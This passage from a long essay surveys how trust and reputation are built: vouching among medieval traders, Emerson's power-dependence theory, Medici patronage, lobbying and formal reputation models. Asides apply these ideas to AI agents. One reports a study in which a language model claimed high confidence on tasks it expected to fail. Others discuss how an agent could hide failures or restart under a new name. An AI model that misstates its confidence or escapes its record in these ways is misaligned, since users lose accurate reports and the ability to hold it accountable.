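Vouching extends the protection of shared contacts to a newcomer who has none, at some risk to the person vouching. Suppose a merchant's business is worth 400 dinars to an agent, and the merchant will withdraw it if a newcomer the agent recommends turns out to be a thief. If the agent puts the chance of that at 1 in 100, the expected cost of the recommendation is 4 dinars. If the chance is 1 in 4, the expected cost is 100 dinars. A sensible agent will risk the smaller amount as a small favour but not the larger one. The recommendation is therefore evidence that the agent trusts the newcomer, and it is much stronger evidence than a recommendation from someone with nothing to lose.

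This is also why a single introduction can replace years of acquaintance. The merchant has learned over years whether to believe the agent, who has learned the same about the newcomer, and the introduction lets the merchant rely on both judgments. It also discourages the newcomer from stealing from the merchant, because they would now lose the agent's friendship as well.

Maghribi traders did substantial work in exchange for introductions. Bernstein says a minor trader might spend two weeks gathering flax for an important one, who could fully return the favor with a short note introducing him to other traders. Nahray ben Nissim, the most prominent merchant of the later eleventh century, began as an apprentice to an uncle in the powerful Taherti family. The Tahertis later helped him form ties with the Tustaris, another great trading house, and one of them wrote that he had stood surety for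 Nahray, which meant risking money as well as his reputation.

An introduction is only as reliable as the judgement of the person vouching, and some frauds have spread through introductions from one respected victim to the next.

### Outsiders

In Greif's model, a member who has cheated is a bad risk because the other members will not hire him, whatever he does next. An outsider is a bad risk for the same reason, even if he has never cheated anyone. He does not expect other members to hire him, so he gains little by impressing them, and a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Greif thinks this is why the Maghribi traders used so few outsiders as agents. Even by his critics' examples, they had at most ten Muslim agents and partners, compared with at least 550 Maghribi ones. In Genoa, by contrast, 33% of the people in long-distance trade in the early 1190s were foreigners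 or came from nearby towns. Religious hostility could also explain the traders' choice, but Greif points out that Jews and Muslims cooperated in many other kinds of business.

Outsiders can sometimes deliberately create the contacts they lack. *Contracts Without Courts or Clans*, a study of reinsurance (the business of insuring insurers), describes companies that invest in a relationship and then connect each other to their own contacts. News of bad behaviour can then spread easily, and the companies can take on riskier deals. Others deal with strangers through auditors, licensing bodies and similar guardians. In *The Social Control Of Impersonal Trust*, a reply to Granovetter, the sociologist Susan Shapiro pointed out that people then have to trust the guardians.

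An AI agent writing to a company for the first time would usually be an outsider, with no former colleague for the company to ring. It could gain shared contacts quickly if many people in the same trade used it under one name, because they could compare notes about it as the merchants of Fustat did about an agent in Palermo. But the threat of losing their business would keep it honest only if it, or whoever controlled it, wanted that business and could not start again under another name. The argument that standing takes time and a personal history looks weaker if an agent can rely on somebody else's history, since a well-placed person who had worked with it for years could introduce it in an afternoon.

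## How patronage and elite ties turn trust into power

A merchant who trusts an agent with his goods gives the agent some power over him, but the agent also needs the merchant's business. The one who could more easily do without the other is in a position to make demands. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) states this as the rule that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A.

Emerson argued that B depends on A more if B badly wants something A can provide, and less if B can get it elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance A could overcome, so nobody may notice it until A asks for something B would rather not do. B can also have power over A. Two old business partners can have great power over each other without either being in charge, while a bank with many applicants has a clear advantage over a builder who can find no other lender. Emerson therefore thought it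 meant little to call somebody powerful without saying over whom.

### The person in the middle

Emerson's main example is children's play. Suppose Anna and Ben are each other's only playmates, so they take turns choosing the game. Then Carla moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know Anna but not Ben. If Ben refuses Anna's game, Anna can play with Carla, but Ben has to play alone. Emerson predicted that Anna would slowly come to dominate Ben, even if neither understood why. This could happen without any change in how much Ben likes or trusts Anna.

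The same thing can happen with money. Suppose Anna can make one deal a day, with either Ben or Carla, and each deal earns £24 for the pair to split. If Ben insists on half, Carla can offer Anna £13, because keeping £11 is better than getting nothing. Ben then has the same reason to offer £14, and the bidding continues until Anna gets nearly all the money. But if Anna could make a deal with both of them every day, neither would risk being left out, and she would lose most of her advantage.

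Emerson later tested these ideas with Karen Cook. In experiments they published in 1978, people bargained over points through computers. Those with better alternatives than their partners gradually took a larger share, although they used their advantage less once everyone could see how unequal the profits were. A 1983 experiment by Cook, Emerson and two colleagues suggested that being central does not by itself make someone powerful. In a chain of five people, the second and fourth had the most power, because each had a neighbour at the end of the chain with no other good partner. The person in the centre had to deal with one of these two, but neither of them needed to deal with the person in the centre.

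Most of these experiments used binding bargains, which are a poor model of favours between friends. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* reports an experiment that compared the two. The results partly supported the prediction that people would exploit an advantage less when they exchanged favours without negotiating. Lawler and Yoon's *Commitment in exchange relations* reports three experiments in which people with more equal power became more committed to each other, staying together despite attractive alternatives and giving each other small gifts. This suggests that someone who dominates a relationship may get obedience without much loyalty, though laboratory relationships are very short.

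### How the weaker side can respond

Emerson listed four changes that would make the relationship between Anna and Ben more equal. Ben could lose interest in playing, or find another friend, perhaps Carla. He could make Anna value his company more, for instance by admiring her. He and Carla could also agree to deal with Anna only together, as workers do with an employer when they form a union.

Emerson thought groups give status to their most useful members to keep them. Those members could easily leave, because other groups want them too. Praise and prestige are easy for the group to give, and the member would lose them by leaving.

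A person who wants to stay powerful therefore has reasons to keep followers interested, limit their alternatives and keep them apart from one another, and patrons have often managed to do all three.

### Patronage

Patronage is a lasting exchange in which a powerful person gives protection or posts in return for loyalty and service. The political scientist James Scott, in *Patron-Client Politics and Political Change in Southeast Asia* (1972), describes it as a kind of friendship between unequals in which each side expects to gain. A landlord might lend a tenant rice after a bad harvest and speak for him when the police call. The tenant might help at the landlord's family weddings and vote as the landlord asks. They don't write down what each owes the other, and the tenant may wait years for the landlord's help, so each has to trust the other to some extent.

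These relationships can form long chains. The landlord may be the client of a district politician, who needs the tenants' votes and can get the landlord a road or a licence. The landlord's access to the politician gives him some of his power over his tenants, and his influence over them makes him useful to the politician. Emerson's rule applies at each link. If a second landlord in the village starts offering rice, or the politician begins to visit the tenants directly, the first landlord becomes easier to replace.

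*The Costs of Patronage* (Xu, 2017) measures what a tie to a patron was worth in the British Empire. Until 1930, the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a politician, had wide discretion over who became a governor. He could not watch governors closely from London, so he had a reason to prefer men he trusted. Xu collected data on the careers of 456 governors in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. Xu counted a governor as connected to the Secretary of State if both belonged to the hereditary aristocracy, both had attended Eton, both had attended Oxford or Cambridge, or the two were blood relatives within 16 steps on a family tree.

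Well-connected governors might also have been more capable, so Xu compared each governor with himself at different times. Ministers lasted about three years on average, and a governor could be related to one minister and have no connection to the next. About 21% of the governors gained or lost a connection this way. The same governor earned about 10% more when he was connected to the minister. Each post had a set salary, so the extra money came from appointments to better-paid colonies, which were usually larger and closer to London.

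Connected governors were also worse at raising revenue. The same governor in the same colony raised about 4% less a year when he had a connection, largely because he granted more exemptions from customs duties. In Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu reports that both the salary gap and the revenue gap disappeared after a 1930 reform gave an independent board oversight of appointments.

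Xu could not observe friendships, and two Oxford graduates may never have met or may have disliked each other, so the estimates are probably too small. The reform also coincided with the Great Depression, which certainly affected colonial revenue, but it is harder to see why the Depression would have ended the salary advantage of the minister's relatives.

Patronage made government worse, though it could have improved it if loyal governors had worked harder for a minister they knew. Xu's explanation is that a connected governor could expect a good posting whatever his results, so he had less reason to annoy the settlers by taxing them. By appointing someone he trusted, the minister lost some of his power over him.

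### How the Medici became the only link

The Medici, a banking family, took control of the republic of Florence in 1434, although their opponents were just as rich. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, put the median wealth of families on the Medici side at 20,874 florins, compared with 21,053 for the rival "oligarchs". The two sides also lived in much the same parts of the city, and differed mainly in how their families were connected to one another.

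Padgett and Ansell used Dale Kent's history of the conflict to map marriages, business partnerships, loans and friendships among 92 elite families. The oligarchs had often married into one another's families. Most Medici supporters had few ties to the elite except through the Medici, and 93% of the families in this position joined the Medici party. Families who had married into the Medici had marriage ties to a median of only two other elite families, compared with 4.5 and 6.5 for the in-laws of two comparable groups of leading oligarchs.

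The Medici's followers mostly didn't make friends with one another and become less dependent, although Emerson's theory predicts that such followers would. The Medici married into old patrician families, usually from other districts, and did business in their own district with "new men", whose families had only recently gained the right to hold office. Only 14% of Medici marriages were within their home quarter of the city, compared with 59% of their business ties. The patricians looked down on the new men and seldom met them, so neither group could easily organise without the Medici.

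The difference mattered in September 1434, when the oligarchs' leader, Rinaldo Albizzi, called his supporters to bring troops to a square and seize the city hall. Only some came, and as Albizzi tried to gather more, others drifted away. The oligarchs had many more ties to one another than the Medici's supporters did, but several families had a plausible claim to lead them, and each kept conferring with its own relatives about what to do. The Medici's supporters quickly came to the government's defence, even though Cosimo de' Medici, the head of the family, was in exile in Venice. The city recalled Cosimo and exiled his enemies.

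According to Padgett and Ansell, Cosimo did not plan this network. After a revolt by wool workers in 1378, the victorious patricians refused to marry into families that had sympathised with the rebels, including the Medici. These families had to look in other districts for marriage partners of equal standing. In the 1420s, when war taxes threatened to ruin many families, new men asked patrician neighbours to protect them from the tax assessors. The oligarchs were already committed to one another and turned them away. The Medici, who by then had a few marriages on both sides, were free to help.

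The case is unusually detailed, but the evidence may exaggerate the pattern. Kent identified Medici supporters mainly from letters to and from the Medici, and oligarchs from lists of people the Medici later exiled. A supporter who dealt with the party only through a cousin would be less likely to appear in the Medici's letters, so the method over-represents families with a direct tie. This bias cannot explain why the Medici's in-laws had so few other marriages, though, or why Albizzi's troops went home.

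### Whom lobbyists know and what they know

It is hard to tell whether people with powerful friends succeed because of those friends or because of the knowledge and ability that attracted them. Lobbying in Washington offers a partial test. Many lobbyists used to work for a member of Congress. They understand legislation and can get their old employer to take a call, but only their understanding of legislation remains useful to clients after that employer retires.

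Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists generated immediately fell by 24%, and it stayed lower for a long time. A 2010 draft, quoted in ph2dot1's *Random charts* (2010), put the loss at around $177,000. The 2012 paper also reports that the loss was larger when the senator was more senior or sat on more powerful committees, as one would expect if clients were paying for access.

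Senators do not leave office at random. A scandal or a shift in public opinion could both end a senator's career and hurt the business of former aides. According to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), the 24% fall in that business did not continue an earlier trend, and it also appeared when a small group of senators left unexpectedly. This makes a common cause less likely. But an aide who spent years with a senator also knows which arguments the senator finds convincing, and this knowledge loses its value when the senator leaves, as the friendship does. The 24% therefore includes the value of both the friendship and the knowledge.

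In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) studied the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 people between 1999 and 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to the politicians whose campaigns they had donated to, and as experts if they worked on a narrow range of issues. Lobbyists with ties to a politician on a health committee tended to work on health. If the politician moved to a defence committee, those lobbyists became more likely to work on defence, which suggests they were not selling only medical expertise.

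Expertise still had some value. Politicians mostly kept ties with lobbyists from their own party, but the experts among their contacts were more likely than the others to come from the opposing side. Bertrand and colleagues interpret this as a sign that politicians wanted the experts' information. Both experts and connected lobbyists earned more than others, but the premium for connections was more consistent. Lobbyists associated with a party also earned more when that party held power. Specialists in an issue did not earn more when it became topical, because other lobbyists started working on it. In Emerson's terms, clients had more alternatives to an expert than to a friend of the committee chairman.

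The 2011 draft by Bertrand and colleagues called the premium for connections "considerably larger" than the one for expertise, but the published version is more careful. Donations are also an imperfect sign of trust, because a lobbyist may give money to a politician they have known for twenty years or to one they hope to meet.

### What investors thought a president was worth

In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), the economist Raymond Fisman used share prices to estimate the value of ties to Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for about three decades. A consultancy had rated companies from one to five by how much they depended on Suharto and his family. Rumours about his health unsettled the Jakarta stock market several times between 1995 and 1997. Fisman found that shares in the more dependent companies fell further, especially when the rumours were bad enough to bring down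 the whole market.

To find the full value of the connection, Fisman had to estimate how far the market would fall if Suharto actually died. Investment bankers told him it might fall by about 20%. On that assumption, ties to Suharto could account for as much as a quarter of the share price of the best-connected companies. The figure depends heavily on the bankers' guess, and it measures investors' expectations. It also depends on separating worry about losing Suharto's patronage from worry about Indonesia in general, since some shares fall further than others on any bad news.

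### What passes with an office, money or a name

Some of this power belongs to a position and passes to whoever holds it next. Emerson's example is a university dean who can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the other lecturers would side with the dean. They would side with the lecturer if the dean ordered the lecturer to polish the dean's car. A new dean has the same support, with the same limits, from the first day. Scott thought patrons who relied on an office were less secure than those who relied on their own skills or land, because someone else could take the office away.

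A newcomer can sometimes buy a position outright. In colonial Peru, governorships were for sale, and they cost more in provinces with more to extract, such as those with mines. These provinces also attracted governors with worse reputations, according to a summary on PoliSciData.

The lobbyists' power came from a personal tie to someone in office. When a senator leaves, a successor takes over the vote and committee seat, and a former aide's friendship with the old senator does not help with the new one. A lobbyist who has done nothing wrong can therefore lose a quarter of his or her revenue overnight. The senator can keep some friendships after leaving office, and many former politicians earn a living from them. Public Citizen's *Revolving Door Class of 2019* (2019) reported that nearly 60% of former members of the previous Congress who had taken jobs outside politics were lobbying or otherwise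 influencing federal policy. Former senators must wait two years before lobbying their old colleagues, and former House members must wait one, although they may advise other lobbyists in the meantime.

Cosimo held office only briefly, serving three two-month terms as head of the city's government and a year on a finance board, yet after 1434 foreign princes went to his house to negotiate. Money helped, since he lent to the city during the wars and privately to supporters. But wealth did not protect the Alberti family, who had been the pope's main bankers before the Medici and whose rivals drove them out of Florence. Padgett and Ansell also point out that the Medici bank employed many members of oligarch families, so it was of little use for organising a party.

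A family name can pass on both trust and distrust. In 1393, a crowd asked Vieri de' Medici to lead a revolt because his late relative Salvestro had been a hero of the wool workers. Vieri calmed the crowd and sent it home, which probably saved the family from worse treatment by the oligarchs. Forty years later, when the oligarchs banned the rest of the clan, they exempted Vieri's descendants. The diarist Giovanni Morelli, by contrast, blamed his marriage into the Alberti family for damaging his career and exposing him to ruinous taxes for twenty years.

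So a newcomer can acquire considerable power by appointment or purchase, as long as others need what the position controls. Buying the kind of support that brought the Medici's followers to the city hall while Cosimo was in Venice is much harder. Even Xu's governors, who made no effort to get their connections, had got them from their parents and schools decades before those connections were useful.

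An AI system cannot have family ties to a minister, but under Emerson's rule power comes from dependence, which does not require affection or a shared past. If removing a system would be too disruptive, it could have power even over staff who distrust it. That power would shrink if they could switch to a competitor's system in a week. It might also belong mostly to the company that could turn the system off, much as a governor's power depended on a minister who could replace him. A ruler might also use machines to depend less on human followers, who would then lose power even if the machines gained none.

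## How long a reputation takes to build in theory

A new governor has the powers of the post from the first day, but people in the colony don't yet know whether he keeps his promises. They find out by dealing with him and hearing how he has dealt with others. Economists have calculated how many dealings this should take, and their answers range from none to several hundred. Much of the difference comes from how untrustworthy people behave while others are still deciding whether to trust them.

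### Learning from a run of successes

Suppose a merchant thinks that 10% of newcomers are reliable and always do what they promise. The rest are unreliable and deliver with probability q each time. The odds that a newcomer is reliable therefore start at 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, each success multiplies those odds by 1/q. After n successes in a row, the odds are:

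(1/9) × (1/q)^n

A single failure settles the matter the other way, since reliable newcomers never fail.

To be 95% sure, the merchant needs odds of 19 to 1, so (1/q)^n has to reach 171. The table gives the number of successes this takes, both for this merchant and for a more suspicious one who starts by thinking that only 1% of newcomers are reliable.

| Chance that an unreliable newcomer delivers (q) | Successes needed, starting from 10% | Successes needed, starting from 1% |
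|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 512 | 751 |

The merchant's initial suspicion matters much less than q. If unreliable newcomers fail half the time, a merchant who starts out ten times as suspicious needs only about three more dealings to trust a newcomer. But when unreliable newcomers nearly always deliver, each success is very weak evidence of reliability, so reliable newcomers have to wait longer to be trusted, although they have done nothing differently.

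The figure of 512 need not be alarming, because if even unreliable newcomers deliver 99% of the time, the merchant can expect good service from the start and may not care which kind of newcomer this is. But the difference matters a great deal if the rare failures come when the most money is at stake. A swindler who repays every small loan and keeps the first large one has a q of 1 for small loans, so no number of small loans will expose him.

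### The chain store and its rivals

The calculation above leaves out the swindler's choice of when to cheat. Economists began to model this kind of choice with a puzzle by the game theorist Reinhard Selten. In it, a chain store faces a possible rival in each of several towns, one town after another. If a rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that costs both money. Intuitively, the chain should fight the early rivals to scare off the later ones.

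Selten showed that this reasoning fails if everyone knows the chain's true interests. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten, so it will share the market. The rival in the second-last town knows that a price war there cannot change what happens in the last, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same argument applies to every earlier town, so every rival opens.

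Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it gains from a price war. A weak chain can then profit by fighting as a strong one would. A rival earns b (a number between 0 and 1) if the chain shares the market, loses 1 − b in a price war, and earns nothing by staying away. When n towns are left, including the rival's own, the rival stays away if it thinks the probability that the chain is strong is above b^n.

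If b is 1/2 and rivals put that probability at 10%, they stay away until only three towns are left, because 10% is more than 1/16 but less than 1/8. Even if they put it at one in a thousand, they stay away while more than ten towns remain.

The rival in the third-last town does open. A weak chain then fights with a probability of one in three, so the total chance of a price war is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3, or 40%. If there is a price war, later rivals raise their estimate that the chain is strong from 10% to 25%. With four towns left, a weak chain would fight about 78% of the time, which is enough to keep the rival away. With five or more left, it would fight for certain, so a price war would leave the estimate at 10%. A rival would then face a price war whether the chain was strong or weak, so the chain's reputation deters even the first rival, before the chain has fought anyone.

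This is a problem for the claim that standing takes time to build. But the result depends on rivals who reason very carefully and know that the chain still has many towns to defend and that later rivals will be watching. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result by giving rivals a different doubt. In their model, every profit-seeking chain would rather share a market than fight over it, but rivals suspect that this one might follow a fixed rule of always fighting. They also found that the more often a firm can use a reputation, the more the reputation is worth and the more the firm will pay to get it. A newcomer who is obviously passing through therefore has little reason to behave well, and other people know this.

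Kreps and Wilson also considered a chain that is unsure about a single rival who can enter repeatedly. Both then have a reputation to protect, and they may fight a long price war, each losing money while waiting for the other to give in.

### A limit on the number of doubtful dealings

The chain store is a special case of a more general result. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) studies someone who deals with a long series of partners, each of whom deals with this person only once but can see the record. If the partners think there is even a small chance that this person always behaves in the way he or she would most like to be able to promise, a patient enough person can do nearly as well as if the promise were binding. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their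 own.

Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short proof. Call the partners' initial belief that the person is committed to the promised behaviour μ. Before each dealing, the partners also have some estimate of how likely the person is to behave as promised this time, whether from commitment or for other reasons. If the person does so, Bayes' rule divides the belief in commitment by that estimate. After t dealings, all of which went as promised, the belief is:

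μ / (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)

where π₁ is the estimate before dealing 1, and so on. A belief cannot exceed 1, so the product on the bottom cannot fall below μ. If k of the estimates were no higher than some level π, the product is at most π^k. So π^k must be at least μ, and therefore:

k ≤ ln(μ) / ln(π)

If μ is 0.01 and π is 0.5, the formula gives 4.61/0.69, or about 6.6, so there can be at most six dealings in which partners think good behaviour is at most 50% likely. Each time they see good behaviour in such a dealing, their belief in commitment at least doubles. It starts at 1% and reaches at least 64% after six doublings. A seventh would take it to at least 128%, which is impossible.

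If partners with more to lose want to be 90% sure before they cooperate, the limit is 43 dealings. If they want only even odds but start with a belief of one in a million, the limit is 19. A belief of exactly zero stays at zero, so someone who is certain that no foreigner, or no machine, could be honest will learn nothing from the record.

The limit applies to the number of doubtful dealings, which need not come first or in a row. The 512 successes in the table do not contradict it. None of those dealings was doubtful, because the merchant expected good service about 99% of the time from the beginning.

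Patience matters because the doubtful dealings may all come at the start. Suppose good behaviour earns nothing in those six dealings and the full amount afterwards. The result then guarantees the person 0.99^6, or 94%, of what a binding promise would have earned if each dealing is worth 1% less to them than the one before, but only 26% if each is worth 20% less.

Levine and Fudenberg noted a complication when the two sides act at different times, because different strategies can then look the same to an observer. If nobody lends to a newcomer, for example, nobody can find out whether the newcomer repays.

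### Why reputations fade

The partners so far have seen exactly what the person did. Customers often see only a result, such as whether a roof leaks, that depends on luck as well as the builder's care. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) found in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that under these conditions nobody can keep a reputation forever for behaviour that goes against their immediate interest.

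Suppose a careful builder's roofs are sound 90% of the time and a careless builder's 50% of the time. If customers start out 50% sure that a builder is careful, one leak lowers their confidence to 17%. If they start out 99% sure, one leak lowers it only to 95%, because they mostly blame bad luck. The builder with the best reputation therefore risks the least by cutting corners once. But if the builder does it often enough, customers will eventually see more leaks than bad luck can explain.

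An ordinary builder cannot avoid this by behaving exactly like a builder who would never cut corners. If customers expected the two to take equal care, they would learn nothing from a leak about which one they had hired, so they would not react to it. The ordinary builder would then have no reason to take care.

This does not contradict the earlier result, which Fudenberg and Levine extended to uncertain observation in 1992. That result concerns a patient player's average earnings, calculated from the beginning, and a reputation can fade so late that the average barely changes. Cripps and colleagues think a realistic model of lasting reputation needs some way to renew people's uncertainty. For instance, if a business might have changed hands recently, customers have a reason to keep watching its results.

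### What newcomers pay

A newcomer with no record usually has to accept worse terms. The economist Carl Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how much worse in a market where buyers discover quality only after they have paid. In the simplest version, the price of a good product is:

price = cost + r × (cost − cost of the worst product allowed)

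where r is the interest rate over the time between one sale and the next.

Suppose a careful repair costs a garage £100, the worst legal repair costs £60, and r is 10%. The price of a careful repair is then £104. A garage that secretly does the £60 repair makes £44 once and then has to close. An honest garage makes £4 now and £4 on every later repair, which is also worth £44 today. At any lower price, a garage would make more money by cheating.

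A new garage can charge only £60, even if it does a good repair that costs it £100. If customers paid unknown garages £70, cheats could open, make £10 on a bad repair and disappear. An honest newcomer loses £40 on its first job, and its later profits of £4 per repair are worth just enough to make up for that loss. In this model, the advantage of established garages, which can look unfair, is only a return on what they lost at the beginning.

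Shapiro's simplest version assumes that customers judge a garage by its most recent job, so a new garage has to take a loss on only one job to earn a reputation. Being new costs more if customers buy rarely, change their minds slowly or take a long time to notice faults. If customers discovered a bad repair only after five rounds of sales, the garage would lose £40 on each of its first five jobs, and the price of a careful repair would have to rise to about £124.

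### Starting small

Partners can also protect themselves by risking very little with a newcomer at first. Watson (1999), in *Starting Small and Renegotiation*, modelled two partners who are unsure of each other and decide together how much to risk as they go along. They begin with low stakes and raise them over time. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, applied the idea to firms that give a supplier in a developing country a trial order or pilot project to find out whether it can handle a large order.

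How fast the stakes rise matters. Suppose a thief gains nothing from honest dealings and values £1 at the next dealing at 90p now. If the stakes rise by 10% each time, he can steal £10 now or £11 next time, which is worth only £9.90 to him, so he takes the £10 and the loss is small. But if one honest dealing is enough to raise the stakes from £10 to £10,000, he will return the £10 and wait. At 10% a time, it takes 73 increases to get from £10 to £10,000.

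Honest partners would like to skip the remaining steps once they pass the point by which a thief would have stolen. But if a thief expects them to skip ahead, he will wait, so it matters whether partners can stick to a schedule. According to *Starting Small and Commitment*, a related paper, the best arrangements separate good partners from bad ones quickly, and good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at first. The separation is slower in Watson's 1999 model, where partners can renegotiate.

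### Names that people can drop

A bad record is no punishment for someone who can leave it behind. Identity persistence is how hard it is to abandon a name and its record and start again under another. It was fairly high in eleventh-century Fustat and is often very low online. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend in an internet support group for eating disorders. When the group found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another, and at last report she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

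In Friedman and Resnick's model, people meet in random pairs and decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gains 1. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. When names are permanent, people can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and almost nobody misbehaves. This no longer works if people can change their names at will, because a cheat can take the 2 and return in the next round as a newcomer.

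People can still cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway to become veterans themselves. A veteran who takes a new name has to start again as a newcomer, and so has a reason to protect the old name. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement produces much more cooperation in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. If everybody instead stopped cooperating as soon as anybody cheated, a single mistake or one malicious person would end cooperation for everyone.

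Honest newcomers therefore lose out because other people could cheat and return under a new name. In the model, the loss is small. If people stay for ten rounds on average, each loses about half the value of one round of cooperation, or roughly 5% of the total. These dues would have to be much larger if a cheat could steal more in one round. In practice, dues take many forms. Among people who traded cards for the game *Magic* online, for example, the one without a reputation had to mail their card first and hope that the other would reciprocate.

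Friedman and Resnick also found that dues paid to veterans waste less than low-stakes dealings between newcomers, because someone benefits from the dues. An entry fee for each new name works similarly, but it can shut out poor people and still be too small to deter rich ones. They preferred to have a trusted intermediary give each person one pseudonym per community. The intermediary can use encryption to certify the pseudonym without seeing it, so people stay anonymous but cannot start again under a new name. Anyone using an ordinary throwaway name would look suspicious. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies the same concern to AI agents that can restart under new names.

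### When a signal can replace a record

Some people enter a market too rarely to build a reputation there. Most people, for example, look for a job only a few times in their lives, so employers judge them partly by signals such as education. The economist Michael Spence asked in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) when such signals would be informative.

In his example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able workers 1. A level of education y costs a less able worker y, in effort as well as money, but costs an able worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education is at least y* and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker will not get that education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and an able worker will get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. If y* is 1.5, for example, education leaves an able worker with 1.25 but would leave a less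 able worker with 0.5.

Education in this example does not make anyone better at the job. It signals ability only because it costs able people less. If it cost everyone the same, either both groups would get it or neither would, and the employer would learn nothing. A requirement of 1.9 separates the two groups no better than one of 1.1, so able people may spend far more on education than they need to.

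A signal like this can save a newcomer from a long run of badly paid trial jobs. It shortens the total wait only if the newcomer can acquire it faster than they could build a record, and a degree takes years. The newcomer also relies partly on the record of earlier workers with the same qualification, because without experience of those workers, the employer would have nothing to confirm the belief that graduates are worth more.

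### Dealings and days

None of these models requires a reputation to take years. Kreps and Wilson considered a case where the chain store and a rival met more often for proportionately smaller stakes. The outcome depended on how many chances the chain had left to show its toughness, regardless of how long that took. Similarly, a merchant who needs to see 24 successes from a newcomer will wait two years if the newcomer does one job a month, but only a day if the newcomer does 24 jobs a day. An AI system with many customers could easily work that fast.

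But the merchant has to see how the jobs turned out. Twenty-four pieces of pension advice in one day prove very little until the clients retire. A newcomer may also be able to hide its failures. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is about a task. The user sees the agent's result only after handing the task over, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence and leaving the task to the user. A language model placed in the agent's role mostly exaggerated instead, and claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

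The jobs must also be independent tests. With a q of 0.5, eight independent successes raise the merchant's belief that the newcomer is reliable from 10% to 97%. If all eight depend on the same piece of luck, an unreliable newcomer will succeed at all of them half the time, and the belief rises only to 18%. A thousand customers who use copies of one AI model on the same kind of problem may have much less evidence of its reliability than they think.

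Finally, small jobs are poor evidence about large ones, and more frequent dealings make them poorer evidence still. The thief who stole £10 did so because he disliked waiting for the next dealing. If dealings come ten times as often, he loses only about a tenth as much by waiting, so his partner can safely raise the stakes by only about 1% each time instead of 10%. Getting from £10 to £10,000 then takes nearly 700 increases instead of 73, so it takes about as many months as before.

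## How fast trust grows in practice, with people and with AI

In economists' models, a newcomer earns trust through a certain number of good dealings, but people also come to trust each other over meals and long evenings, which are hard to count that way. Researchers have measured how quickly several kinds of trust grow, from friendship to an online buyer's confidence. The results vary enormously, largely because people come to feel close to someone much sooner than they become willing to risk something important on them.

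### Hours of friendship

Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, estimated that people need 40 to 60 hours together to become casual friends, 80 to 100 to become friends and more than 200 to become good friends. According to the University of Kansas' *How to make friends?* (2018), Hall surveyed 355 adults who had moved home in the previous six months and asked each about one person they had met since. He then followed 112 first-year students through their first weeks at university. Time spent working together contributed less to friendship than time spent relaxing.

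Two people who meet for two hours a week would take about two years to reach 200 hours. Some of Hall's students spent a third of their waking hours in a month with one friend, which is roughly 160 hours, so they could reach 200 in less than six weeks. But people spend more time with those they already like, so the hours are partly a result of the friendship, and Hall's figures don't show that 200 hours with just anybody would produce a good friend.

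Strangers can feel close sooner if their conversation gradually becomes more personal. For *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (1997), Aron, Melinat and colleagues paired students who didn't know each other and gave them 45 minutes of questions and tasks. Some pairs were given small talk, while others were given questions that became steadily more personal. On a seven-point scale, the second group rated their closeness at 4.06 on average, compared with 3.25 for the small-talk group. Matching people who agreed on important issues made no clear difference, and neither did telling them to expect to like each other.

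Aron and colleagues compared these ratings with how other students at the same university had rated their closest relationship. After 45 minutes, the average experimental pair felt closer than about 30% of those students felt to the person they were closest to. This is hard to take literally, and the researchers admitted that people may use such a scale differently in an experiment. About seven weeks after one of the experiments, 57% of 58 pairs had talked again and 35% had done something together, but they were all taking the same course, so some might have done so anyway.

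The researchers thought their procedure was unlikely to produce loyalty, dependence or commitment. Those parts of a relationship matter most to someone who needs a favour, so closeness built in 45 minutes would not help the minister's adviser much.

Some people have to rely on each other before they know each other. A co-pilot may meet the captain an hour before take-off, and film crews often consist largely of strangers. In 1996, the organisational researchers Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer called the trust that forms in such temporary teams "swift trust". Members mostly judge each other by their roles. The co-pilot can trust the captain quickly by assuming that the airline has already done the slow work of training and testing. Swift trust is also narrow. The co-pilot trusts the captain to land the plane, but probably wouldn't lend the captain money.

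### What a first record is worth

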